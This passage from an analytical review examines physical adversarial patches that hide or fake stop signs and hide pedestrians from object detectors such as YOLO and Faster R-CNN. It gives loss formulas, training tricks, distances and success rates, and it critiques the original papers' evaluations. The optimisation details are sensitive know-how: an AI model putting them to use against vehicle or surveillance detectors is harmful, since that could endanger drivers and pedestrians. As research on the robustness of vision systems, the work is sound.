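A printed picture of a stop sign is the simple alternative for creation attacks, and the same critique points out that cars already encounter pedestrians with road signs on their shirts. But such a picture is obvious to anyone who walks past, while the stickers on the cupboard were meant to be ignored. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the stickers for denial of service, by making a road-sign detector report many signs that are not there.

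## Hiding and faking a stop sign at up to 25 metres

The 2018 stickers hid a stop sign from cameras at most 9 metres away, and the stickers that created false signs worked within 3 metres. In a paper finalised in November 2019, Zhao and colleagues cite a Queensland government table that gives a car's braking distance from 60 km/h on a dry road as about 20 metres. They therefore aimed for attacks that worked at distances up to 25 metres and angles up to 60 degrees to either side. They mainly attacked YOLO v3, which is much better than YOLO v2 at finding small and distant objects, but also made hiding patterns for Faster R-CNN.

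### The hiding loss and the hidden layers

For the hiding attack, Zhao and colleagues stuck printed patches on a real stop sign. They chose the size by simulation, with 10,000 test images for each patch. Success reached 90% when the patch covered about a fifth of the sign and levelled off near 97% at a quarter, so they covered 20% to 25% of the sign in all their tests. Their loss has three terms:

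$$J_h = \alpha\, o_N + \beta\, p_N(y) + \frac{c}{d_f}$$

Here $N$ is the detector's prediction for the sign, $o_N$ is its objectness, and $p_N(y)$ is its stop-sign probability. The term $d_f$ measures how much the pattern changes the detector's internal representation of the sign. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are 1, 1 and 0.1.

The first two terms add the scores that the detector multiplies, so minimising them can favour the wrong pattern. Suppose one pattern leaves an objectness of 0.05 and a class probability of 0.95, while another leaves both at 0.48. The sums are 1.00 and 0.96, so the optimiser would select the second pattern, even though its detection confidence is 0.23, compared with 0.05 for the first.

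The third term was new. A detector has dozens of hidden layers between the image and the list of boxes. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, and each map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned filter responds at each place. Zhao and colleagues compute $d_f$ as follows.

1. They take two images with the same background, sign, size, viewing angle and light. The only difference is that one sign carries the pattern. They run the detector on both.
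2. They take the feature maps of one hidden layer for each image and crop them to the sign. Convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, so they only have to scale the sign's coordinates. If the image is 416 pixels wide and the map 52 cells wide, a sign that spans 24 pixels spans 3 cells.
3. They average each cropped map to a single number. A crop of 3 by 3 cells from a layer with 256 filters becomes a list of 256 numbers, which they normalise.
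4. They add up the squared differences between the two lists.

Because of the averaging, a pattern changes $d_f$ only if it changes how much of each feature is present. Just moving a feature from one corner of the sign to another leaves $d_f$ the same.

The third term of the loss contains the inverse of $d_f$, so lowering the loss makes this difference larger. When $d_f$ is 0.01, the term equals 10 and outweighs the other two, which cannot exceed 1 each. Once $d_f$ has grown to 0.5, the term is only 0.2, and the optimiser works mostly on the scores.

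The reasoning is that if the sign's features are wrong in the early layers, the later layers can recover less of them when the view changes. Using every layer would make the optimisation too complex, so Zhao and colleagues used one layer for each size of feature map in YOLO v3's feature extractor. The gradients of early layers tend to be large and can outweigh the two scores, so they adjusted $c$ to prevent this.

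With the camera straight in front of the sign and between 5 and 25 metres away, the share of frames in which YOLO v3 missed the sign rose modestly, from 53% to 60%. Zhao and colleagues also measured the disturbance inside the network and found that it reached more layers after the same number of steps. The third term directly optimises for this disturbance, so the measurement can't establish that the disturbance caused the increase in missed frames.

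### Realistic backgrounds and a pole

Changing the images used in the optimisation produced the larger gain. Earlier attacks pasted the object onto random backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues suspected that detectors also rely on the surroundings and on whether the object looks complete, since a stop sign in a training photograph usually stands on a pole beside a road. To test this, they filmed the sign with and without a pole, indoors and outdoors, and repeated the comparison on 10,000 digital images. The table gives the success rates of the hiding attack.

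| Detector and sign | Filmed indoors | Filmed outdoors | Digital, indoor background | Digital, outdoor background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3, with pole | 92.4% | 53% | 89% | 73% |
| YOLO v3, no pole | 100% | 76.6% | 97% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN, with pole | 75.1% | 67% | 93% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN, no pole | 91.1% | 81% | 99% | 94% |

A sign on a pole outdoors is the hardest to hide in every comparison. The filmed tests cannot separate the effect of the background from that of the light, because both differ between a laboratory and a street. In the digital tests, which can separate them, an outdoor background alone reduced the attack's success against YOLO v3 by 16 points when the sign had a pole. The difference in the filmed tests was 39 points, so other outdoor conditions probably account for much of the rest.

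The paper's abstract reports the 92.4% in the first row alongside distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees, but the figure comes from an indoor video with the camera facing the sign. The corresponding outdoor figure is 53%.

Realistic scenes make the optimisation harder because the pole and the road add evidence for a stop sign. For example, a weak pattern might lower the detector's confidence to 0.1 on a random background but only to 0.6 on a pole beside a road. Training on random backgrounds would then leave the optimiser little to improve, because the loss is already low. The loss is still high on realistic backgrounds, so the optimiser keeps changing the pattern until it works there too.

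Zhao and colleagues collected the scenes with an image search engine. If a photograph already contained a stop sign, a detector located it, and their program estimated the viewing angle as the arccosine of the detected box's width divided by its height. A box half as wide as it is tall gives 60 degrees. The program then resized and tilted the patched sign to match, varied its brightness and pasted it over the original. If a photograph showed a road without a sign, a segmentation program, which labels each pixel, found the road, and their program placed the patched sign beside it.

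The backgrounds raised the success rate outdoors, with the sign on a pole, from 31% to 53% on YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. Adding hidden-layer features raised the YOLO v3 rate further, to 60%. The backgrounds accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement on YOLO v3.

Zhao and colleagues capped the colour saturation of each pixel instead of using a non-printability score, because they had noticed that printers reproduce dull colours more accurately. They also averaged the gradient over many transformed images before each change to the pattern. This cut the number of changes from 50,000 to 500, and the computing time for a hiding pattern from almost three hours to 35 minutes.

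### The appearing loss and the nested pattern

For the appearing attack, Zhao and colleagues printed a poster 60 centimetres square, designed to make YOLO v3 detect a stop sign. They specified which of the many candidate boxes the loss should target, which Eykholt and colleagues had left open in their creation loss.

YOLO v3 divides the image into three grids, for large, medium and small objects, and reports an object if any grid detects one. The attack always targets the finest grid, which has 52 by 52 cells, on the grounds that the part of the network for small objects relies on few pixels and is easier to deceive.

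In each training image, the program knows where it has pasted the poster and how large it is, and calculates from this which prediction to raise. In an image 416 pixels wide, each cell of the finest grid is 8 pixels across. A poster centred 200 pixels from the left and 120 from the top falls in column 25 and row 15, counting from zero. If the poster moves to another position in the next image, the program recalculates the cell. With $N_p$ for the prediction found in this way, the loss is

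$$J_a = 1 - o_{N_p} + \beta \sum_j \big|p_{N_p,j} - y_j\big|^2$$

where $y_j$ is the target for class $j$, naturally 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class. Lowering the loss raises the objectness at that place and the probability of a stop sign, and reduces the probabilities of other classes. Both parts act from the start, whereas the creation loss of 2018 worked on the objectness first and the class afterwards.

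The poster's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it appears five times as wide at 5 metres as at 25. Close up, it covers far more than the small region that the finest grid is meant to recognise. A nested pattern solves this problem by making the centre of the poster a complete pattern for short range and the whole poster the pattern for long range. A centre 20 centimetres wide, for example, would look as large from 5 metres as the whole poster does from 15.

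The optimisation builds both at once. With $g$ for the direction that lowers the loss, $\varepsilon$ for a small step and $M$ for a mask that is 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, each step is

$$X \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\begin{cases} X + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g) & \text{if the poster is small in the image} \\ X + \varepsilon\, M \odot \operatorname{sign}(g) & \text{if it is large} \end{cases}$$

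where clipping keeps the pixel values between 0 and 255. A distant view changes the whole poster, and a near view changes only the centre. The two patterns should not interfere, as Zhao and colleagues note, but the rule does not enforce this, because distant views alter the centre too. They credit the nested design with high success rates from 6 to 25 metres.

### Distance, angle and weather

For the main tests, the team filmed the patched sign and the poster with phones, in four distance bands from 5 to 25 metres and at angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. They repeated the tests on a cloudy day and a sunny day, and measured the share of frames in which the attack fooled YOLO v3.

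Hiding the sign worked best from far away and from the side. Averaged over the four angles, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Averaged over all distances, it missed the sign in 83% of frames at 60 degrees and 60% from straight ahead. The attack stayed effective in both kinds of weather.

The appearing attack followed the opposite trend. On the cloudy day, the poster succeeded in over 98% of frames at every angle when the camera was 5 to 10 metres away. At 10 to 15 metres, it succeeded in over 70%, but only at angles up to 45 degrees. From straight ahead, success stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. On the sunny day, success fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to reflections from the poster.

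A stop sign covers fewer pixels when the camera is far away or off to the side, so a pattern can hide it from the detector more easily. Faking a sign becomes harder, because distance and angle blur or distort the features the detector has to recognise.

A detector also misses unaltered signs more often under those conditions, so the same trend could appear without any attack. The paper's appendix includes a control for this, the share of frames in which YOLO v3 found the unaltered sign. The last column below uses the other two to calculate the share of detections that the pattern removed.

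| Frames | Missed with the pattern | Missed without it | Detections removed by the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m, all angles | 70% | 0.5% | 70% |
| 20–25 m, all angles | 89% | 15% | 87% |
| Straight ahead, all distances | 60% | 2% | 59% |
| 60 degrees, all distances | 83% | 9% | 81% |

The advantage at wide angles is therefore mostly real, but the one at long range is harder to judge. The pattern removed a larger share of the detections at long range, but there were fewer to remove. It removed detections in about 70 of every 100 frames at the shorter range and 74 at the longer one.

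Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested the attack independently. They printed full-size signs from the images Zhao and colleagues had used and shared with them. They filmed the signs at the roadside from the path a car would take, and analysed at least 400 frames for each range.

| Distance | Plain sign found by YOLO v3 | Patterned sign found |
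|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 93.7% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20–25 m | 80.1% | 38.2% |
| 25–30 m | 11.8% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 6.7% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 1.0% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% |

In both tests, the pattern hid the sign mainly from far away, but it was much weaker in Wang and colleagues' test. At 10 to 15 metres it had no effect, whereas Zhao and colleagues had measured a 70% success rate. Wang and colleagues may have used a differently trained copy of YOLO v3, which would mean that the pattern depends heavily on the exact weights it was optimised on. They suspect a mismatch of this kind for Faster R-CNN, on which the attack succeeded in only 5.2% of cases overall.

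Their overall success rate on YOLO v3, averaged over the nine ranges, was 53.1%. By the same calculation the plain sign would score 44.5%, because YOLO v3 rarely detects any stop sign beyond 25 metres in these videos. Most of the apparent success therefore comes from YOLO v3 missing distant signs, as it would without an attack.

Hiding does not always work better at a greater distance. The printed patches for hiding people in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* became less effective as the camera moved away. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) also describes a patch that worked best up close, in a test with an A4 sheet on a pedestrian's chest and a car approaching from 20 metres. A small version of YOLO v4 failed to detect the person continuously for more than two seconds, but only once the car was within 4 metres. When the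 pedestrian wore a blank sheet instead, the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9.

At greater distances, the camera captures less detail of both the object and the pattern meant to disrupt detection, and the result depends on which becomes too indistinct first. A person is more than twice as tall as a stop sign, and an A4 sheet covers only a small part of the body, so the detector can probably still recognise the person at distances where the camera no longer resolves the sheet.

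### The best 100 frames

Zhao and colleagues also made hiding patches that could pass for graffiti or small advertisements. Some contained a picture, such as a clock, while others were shaped like a butterfly or a company logo, formed letters, or had a red tint to match the sign. They filmed each patch while moving from 25 metres to about 1 metre and give two success rates for each video. The first is the share of all frames in which the patch hid the sign, and the second is the highest such share in any 100 consecutive frames filmed from beyond 10 metres. These are the outdoor results.

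| Patch | YOLO v3, all frames | YOLO v3, best 100 | Faster R-CNN, all frames | Faster R-CNN, best 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 53% | 93% | 78.1% | 99% |
| Outline | 76.5% | 99% | 87.8% | 99% |
| Letters | 65% | 94% | 79.6% | 99% |
| Red tint | 30% | 81% | 31.2% | 70% |

The second measure is higher because it uses only the best 100-frame stretch of the video, chosen after the fact from the distances at which hiding works best. The video of the picture patch on YOLO v3 has 963 frames and covers about 24 metres, so 100 frames correspond to roughly 2.5 metres of the approach at a steady pace. The detector missed the sign in 93 frames of the best such stretch and in about 48% of the other 863 frames. The red patch failed to hide the sign in most frames on both detectors, probably because its colour was too close to the sign's own, but even this patch reaches 81% by the second measure.

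The measure was meant to show whether a detector could fail for long enough to cause a wrong decision, and 100 frames last 3.3 seconds. But the camera in this video moved at less than 3 km/h. A car at 30 km/h covers the whole 25 metres in 3 seconds, or 90 frames. The entire approach would fit inside the 100-frame window, so the success rate over the whole approach is the relevant figure at that speed.

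### From a moving car

Zhao and colleagues measured this in a driving test on a sunny day. They placed the patched sign or the poster at the side of a straight road, and then at the corner of a crossroads where the car turned left. A passenger filmed from the front seat, starting 25 metres away, and the team ran the detector on the recordings.

| Attack and speed | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|
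| Hiding, 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Hiding, 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Appearing, 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Appearing, 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

Speed made little difference to hiding, so motion blur does not seem to be a serious obstacle at 30 km/h. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of over 72% at that speed, but the rate for hiding at the crossroads was 60%. The samples are also small. One pass at 30 km/h yields about 90 frames at 30 frames per second, and the paper does not give the number of passes.

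The tests covered distances that matter for braking, but earlier tests had done so too. Zhao and colleagues compare their 25 metres with 12 metres for *ShapeShifter*, but that figure comes from its indoor photographs, and its drive-by test started about 60 metres from the sign. However, *ShapeShifter*'s patterns covered the sign's whole red surface, while Zhao and colleagues' patches covered at most a quarter of the sign. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) later extended the tests to 30 metres and included filming at night.

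### Transfer to other detectors

Zhao and colleagues tested the patterns on detectors that had not been used to optimise them, running their videos through each one at a threshold of 0.5. SSD is a one-stage detector like YOLO, while R-FCN and Mask R-CNN are two-stage detectors related to Faster R-CNN. Each cell gives the indoor success rate, then the outdoor one.

| Pattern | On YOLO v3 | On Faster R-CNN | On SSD | On R-FCN | On Mask R-CNN |
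|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, made on Faster R-CNN | 98.7%, 76.8% | source model | 90.7%, 78% | 91%, 72% | 85.7%, 58% |
| Hiding, made on YOLO v3 | source model | 21%, 10% | 71.6%, 46% | 52.6%, 19.2% | 49.7%, 9% |
| Appearing, made on YOLO v3 | source model | 51.8%, 48.2% | 0%, 8.4% | 20%, 47.4% | 2%, 56.2% |

Hiding patterns made on Faster R-CNN transferred to other detectors far better than those made on YOLO v3. Outdoors, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 76.8% of frames with the Faster R-CNN pattern, more than with most of the patterns made for YOLO v3. An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses would do better to optimise the pattern on Faster R-CNN, at least among these models.

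The figures for SSD need some caution. SSD could not detect even the unaltered sign beyond 15 metres, so Zhao and colleagues cut its videos to start at about 12.5 metres. They do not report how often the other detectors missed the unaltered sign, so some of those detectors' misses may not have been caused by the pattern.

Outdoors, attacks on Mask R-CNN succeeded in hiding a stop sign at a rate of 9% and in creating a false one at 56.2%. Indoors, the rates were 49.7% for hiding and 2% for creating. The background can explain this reversal, since a stop sign is more plausible on a street, which makes real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to create. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the outdoor results arose because Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, but a fixed sensitivity cannot explain why the indoor results were reversed.

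## A printed patch that hides a person

Every stop sign is a red octagon with the same word on it, so a pattern that hides one will probably hide the next. Thys and colleagues, who made what they believe was the first printed patch to hide people, say people are harder to hide because their clothes, skin colour, size and pose vary, and because they appear in many more settings than stop signs do. They also note that the same person looks different from the front and from behind, and that a body has no fixed spot for a patch. A single pattern has to work despite all this, on people who were not in the training photographs.

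### Placing the patch

Thys and colleagues trained on real photographs of many people, whereas the earlier stop-sign attacks had mostly transformed an image of a single sign. They used the Inria pedestrian dataset, which has 614 training images and 288 test images. At each step, their program pasted the current patch at the centre of every person YOLOv2 had detected, with the random changes of angle, size and light described earlier. They avoided larger datasets such as MS COCO, where a hand alone can be labelled "person", because the program would have no consistent place to put the patch.

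Because the detector supplies the boxes, an attacker could also train on footage from the scene under surveillance. Thys and colleagues expect this to work better than training on a general collection, but they did not test it. Training with a centred patch also has a drawback, since the patch was usually off-centre when it failed to hide someone in the test photographs.

### Objectness, class probability or both

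The loss adds a detection term to the non-printability score and total variation. Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the detection term, each a maximum over all candidate boxes $i$ in the image:

$$\max_i o_i, \qquad \max_i p_i(\text{person}), \qquad \max_i o_i\, p_i(\text{person})$$

These are the highest objectness, the highest class probability and the highest detection confidence.

To test the patches, Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on the unaltered test photographs and treated its detections as the correct answers. Recall without a patch is therefore 100%, and the other recall figures are the share of those detections that remain when a patch is added. They set the detection threshold at 0.4, where precision equals recall on the unaltered photographs, and describe the remaining detections as the alarms a surveillance system would still raise. The last column below compares each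 patch with the control patch of random noise.

| Patch | Recall | Detections removed, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Random noise | 87.14% | – |
| Lowers class probability | 77.58% | 11% |
| Lowers the product | 39.31% | 55% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% | 70% |

The objectness patch also gave the detector its lowest average precision (AP), which *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports as 25.5%. The value depends heavily on the test. *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 18.6% for the same patch pasted in unchanged, and 32.9% with added noise, rotation and changes of light. A patch of random noise gave an AP of 96% in both tests.

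The class loss probably did so badly for two reasons. First, YOLOv2's class probabilities add up to 1, so "person" can fall only if another class rises. Thys and colleagues found that the optimiser tended to raise another class, and one of their product patches came to look like a teddy bear, which YOLOv2 then reported. A teddy bear is still an object, so a pattern like this need not lower the objectness. If the patch doesn't look enough like a teddy bear in some photograph, the detector reports the person again with a high score. Such a patch is also less likely to work on a detector that has no teddy bear class. Second, the optimiser may waste steps on boxes with almost no objectness, as described for the stop-sign stickers.

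The ranking does not hold for every detector. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on detectors that recognise snacks and fruit, and the product of objectness and class probability did best in every case. This version used the highest probability of any class, so making the detector mistake one item for another did not by itself lower the score. This may be why the product did better than in the 2019 test. Of the two scores used alone, objectness was the better target on YOLOv5 and class probability on Faster R-CNN. Na and colleagues attribute this to Faster R-CNN's separate classification stage.

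Na and colleagues also printed their patches and placed them on shelves in a mock shop, in front of a webcam. Across 150 frames for each of five products, the patches hid snacks in 69.1% of frames and fruit in 77.6%. With a patch of random noise, the detector recognised a snack in all but four frames and a fruit in all but two, so very little of the effect came from covering the products. But packets of the same snack look alike, as stop signs do, while people vary in appearance, so little can be inferred from this result about hiding people.

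### Counting the printed results

To test the patch physically, Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed copy, a card about 40 centimetres square, and published the video. They write that the patch seems to work "quite well" if the person holds it in the right position. They did not count frames or report distances or success rates, so all the numbers in their paper come from patches pasted into images.

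Cheng and colleagues later tested several patches by printing them as posters, attaching them to the T-shirts of three volunteers, and running YOLOv2 on 108 frames for each condition at the three distances. Their own patch, DePatch, is meant to keep working when part of it is damaged. During training, their program divides the patch into a grid of blocks and makes a random 20% to 50% of them transparent at each step, so that the remaining blocks have to work without the others. It also shifts the grid at random, so that no group of pixels always appears together.

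| Condition | Thys and colleagues' patch | DePatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 12.0% | 70.4% |
| 3 metres | 59.3% | 89.8% |
| 4.5 metres | 0% | 83.3% |
| One hand over the poster | 2.1% | 95.8% |
| Outdoors | 25.0% | 56.8% |

The two patches had almost the same AP when pasted in unchanged, 18.6% and 17.8%, so this test did not predict how differently they would perform in print. With 30% of each patch covered in simulation, the APs were much further apart, at 74.7% and 45.9%.

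However, Cheng and colleagues counted a frame as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.5 or if its box fitted the person poorly, with an IoU below 0.5. They acknowledge that DePatch sometimes makes the detector draw a "person" box in the wrong place, which counts as a success under this rule. The printed test also had no blank or random poster as a control.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* compared printed patches in the test described earlier, a drive towards a pedestrian at about 7 km/h. The longest continuous period in which the detector missed the pedestrian was 2.30 seconds with the paper's own patch, P3A, and 0.40 seconds with Thys and colleagues' patch. The paper gives one figure for each patch and reports no repeat runs. The test also put the older patch at a disadvantage because it was printed on A4 paper, which is about half as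 wide as the card Thys and colleagues used.

In its digital tests, the patches' effect depended heavily on the choice of photographs. On eight collections that the P3A researchers had not used for training, most of them high-resolution driving images, Thys and colleagues' patch left YOLOv2 with an AP of 76.3%. Random noise left it with 81.7%, so the patch did little more than cover part of the person. Pedestrians, and therefore the patches on them, take up a smaller part of a driving image than of an Inria photograph. The P3A researchers therefore added wide borders to half of their training images to make the people in them relatively smaller. Their patch reduced the AP to 12.8%.

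### Adding the position of the box to the loss

P3A also changes the loss. It takes the ten candidates with the highest confidence and minimises

$$\max_i\; o_i\, p_i(\text{person})\, \text{IoU}(b_i, b^*)$$

where $b_i$ is the candidate's box and $b^*$ is the box of the largest person in the image. The researchers argue that a loss based on scores alone suppresses the boxes that fit the person well but may leave a looser one, and a car would still brake for that.

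The formula seems poorly suited to this aim, because multiplying by the IoU makes loose boxes count for less. A box around the legs with a confidence of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.2 contributes 0.10. A well-fitting box with a confidence of 0.15 and an IoU of 0.9 contributes 0.135, so the optimiser would target the well-fitting box, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would already discard it. All four versions of the loss in the ablation study include the IoU, so the study does not show what the IoU contributes. The low AP may be due more to the borders and to other training methods that P3A takes from an earlier attack.

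Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, go further with TriPatch, which has a separate loss term for each of three parts of the detector:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{n}\, c_n, \qquad L_{\text{iou}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{n,m}\, \text{IoU}(B_n, B^*_m)\, c_n$$

$$L_{\text{nms}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, \log\!\big(1 + e^{\text{IoU}(B_i, B_j) - \tau_{\text{nms}}}\big)\, c_i c_j$$

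Here $c_n$ is the confidence of a candidate that the detector labels as a person, $B_n$ is its box, and $B^*_m$ is the true box of person $m$. The last mean runs over pairs of the most confident boxes, and $\tau_{\text{nms}}$ is the overlap limit used in non-maximum suppression (NMS), typically 0.5. The full loss is a weighted sum of these three terms and a fourth that keeps the patch smooth, varied in colour and at medium brightness.

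Minimising $L_{\text{det}}$ lowers the confidence directly. The optimiser can reduce $L_{\text{iou}}$ by lowering a box's confidence or by moving the box off the person. The $L_{\text{nms}}$ penalty grows with overlap, so minimising it pushes boxes apart, and separate boxes survive NMS. This defeats Yan and colleagues' intention that confident boxes eliminate one another during NMS. NMS could not remove a person on its own anyway, because it always keeps the most confident box in an overlapping group.

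The term can still help the attack, because it also contains the two confidences. With $\tau_{\text{nms}} = 0.5$, the logarithm is 0.97 for identical boxes and 0.47 for boxes that do not touch, so overlap changes the term by a factor of about two. Lowering both confidences from 0.9 to 0.3 divides it by nine. $L_{\text{nms}}$ therefore works mainly as a second penalty on confidence. Yan and colleagues report that removing any of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5, which is consistent with this explanation.

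They tested TriPatch digitally on eight detectors. The table gives the AP on the Inria photographs, where a detector scores 100% when no patch is present. Each TriPatch figure is for a patch optimised on the detector it attacks.

| Detector | Thys and colleagues' patch | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66% | 0.89% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89% | 11.98% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74% | 2.15% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67% | 18.87% |
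| YOLOv5 | 13.39% | 6.19% |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24% | 7.42% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78% | 6.95% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41% | 28.40% |

TriPatch did better on every detector, though on YOLOv4 the difference is less than one point. The comparison does not include a blank or random patch. The older patch's 5.66% on YOLOv2 is far below the values other researchers measured, so these figures are not comparable with theirs.

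The transfer results are ambiguous because the text and the table conflict about which detector is the victim. According to the table's labels, a patch made on YOLOv2 reduces Faster R-CNN to 1.15%, much lower than the patch made on Faster R-CNN itself does. According to the text, the YOLOv2 patch leaves Faster R-CNN at 44.25%, which is more plausible.

Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 centimetres square, filming from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, both straight ahead and from 30 degrees to either side. They ran 20 trials in each of the nine positions and describe the success rates as high, especially at 1 to 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres a far-range view for surveillance, but many cameras are several metres away, and Cheng and colleagues found that Thys and colleagues' poster never worked at 4.5 metres. At half a metre, a card this size covers much of the visible part of the person,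 and Yan and colleagues did not test a blank card for comparison.

### Balancing two detectors

Thys and colleagues found that their patches transferred poorly to very different detectors such as Faster R-CNN, and suggested optimising on several at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* does this with AdvAD, a patch optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. The loss for each detector $m$ multiplies the average objectness by a classification loss for a target label. The total is a weighted sum of these losses and a total variation penalty. The weights $\alpha_m$ start equal and change at every step by

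$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - \eta \frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial \alpha_m} = \alpha_m - \eta L_m$$

after which the program rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the losses are 0.6 and 0.2 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. The weights go from 0.5 each to 0.44 and 0.48, or 0.478 and 0.522 after rescaling. The rule therefore shifts effort towards the detector that the patch already fools better. Its purpose is to stop the detector with the larger loss from dominating, but it could also lead the optimiser to neglect the harder target.

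Removing the weighting made almost no difference, raising AP by at most 0.4 points on each detector. The table shows the main digital results on MS COCO, with AP averaged over all object classes. SSD was not used in the optimisation.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 58.89% | 46.95% | 56.89% |
| White | 53.75% | 45.61% | 52.07% |
| Thys and colleagues' method, on YOLOv5 | 25.24% | 33.57% | 37.47% |
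| AdvAD | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |

SSD gives the fairest comparison of transfer, because neither patch was optimised on it. AdvAD lowered SSD's AP by 20 points more than a white patch did and 5.4 points more than the older method did. Removing the classification loss weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN by 5 points but slightly strengthened it on YOLOv5 and SSD. This agrees with Na and colleagues' finding that class probability matters more for Faster R-CNN.

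The researchers also put the patch on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and printed it for tests on people and vehicles. They show the results of both as example images and claim high success rates for the printed patch, but give no figures for distance, angle or frames.

### Building the patch from clusters

Total variation discourages the fine detail that a distant camera averages away, but it still allows gradual changes of colour. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* builds the patch from small areas of uniform colour, because averaging within such an area does not change its colour. It still uses the highest objectness as the detection loss and adds total variation with a weight of 2.5.

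The new step comes before the program transforms the patch and pastes it in. An algorithm called SLIC groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour, and gives each group its average colour. Assigning a pixel to one group or another is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so the researchers treat the groups as fixed while they compute the gradient. For a pixel $i$ in a group $S$, with original colour $C_i$ and clustered colours $\hat{C}_k$, it is

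$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{C}_k}$$

So all pixels in a group receive the same change. The program forms new groups at the next step, so their borders can move as the patch develops.

The digital tests again used YOLOv2 and the Inria photographs. Two clustered patches reduced AP to 22.2% and 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for Thys and colleagues' patch and 92.2% for random noise. A patch clustered only after training gave an AP of 30.6%.

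These differences may not be reliable. The researchers also trained a patch by Thys and colleagues' method without the non-printability score, and its AP was 44.6%. That score only favours printable colours and has no obvious reason to help in a digital test, so the gap of almost 20 points between the patches trained with and without it suggests that results can vary widely between training runs. The researchers also tried many settings for the clusters, which gave their method more chances to produce a strong patch. Among other detectors, the clustered patches did slightly better than the older one on Faster R-CNN and DETR, but worse on a small version of YOLOv5, where AP was 37.7% and 44.2% with the clustered patches and 33.3% with the older one.

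The researchers tested the patches physically by showing them on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. This kept pose, position and light the same for every patch and for the two controls, a black screen and random noise. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, and recorded the highest detection score in each frame. The clustered patches usually lowered this score more than Thys and colleagues' patch did. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, and the scores varied erratically between positions. Because a screen avoids a printer's colour errors, the test does not show how well the clustered patches work when printed. With real people who moved and turned, both kinds of patch had only partial success. The researchers also ran physical tests on other detectors, but the results "were not good enough to be reported".

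### Predicting difficulty from the clean image

A patch hides some people and not others, and an attacker normally finds out which only by trying it. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, tested whether the difficulty of an attack can be predicted from the unaltered image. They studied faint digital changes to the whole image, computed separately for each image, rather than printed patches.

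Their predictor estimates how far the image must change before the detector loses a person. It uses three quantities. The margin $g = \log s - \log \tau$ compares the person's detection score $s$ with the threshold $\tau$. The slope $b$ is how fast the margin shrinks when the image changes in the most damaging direction, and the curvature $\kappa$ is how that slope itself changes along the way. After a change of size $r$, the margin is approximately $g - br + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2$. Setting this to zero gives the estimated distance:

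$$r = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

For example, with a score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.25, $g$ is 1.16. If $b$ is 2 and there is no curvature, the distance is 0.58. If $\kappa$ is 1, the slope flattens along the way and the distance grows to 0.71. For an image with several people, Xu and colleagues take the smallest distance, because they count an attack as successful if any one person disappears.

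They tested the predictor on a version of YOLOv8 with images from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, and EventPed, a harder set that includes partly hidden pedestrians and pedestrians at night. They attacked each image for up to 500 steps and recorded the first step at which a person vanished. They then ranked the images by predicted distance and by number of steps, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps, the correlation was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. For TOG, an attack aimed at objectness, it was 0.607 on BDD100K and 0.701 on EventPed.

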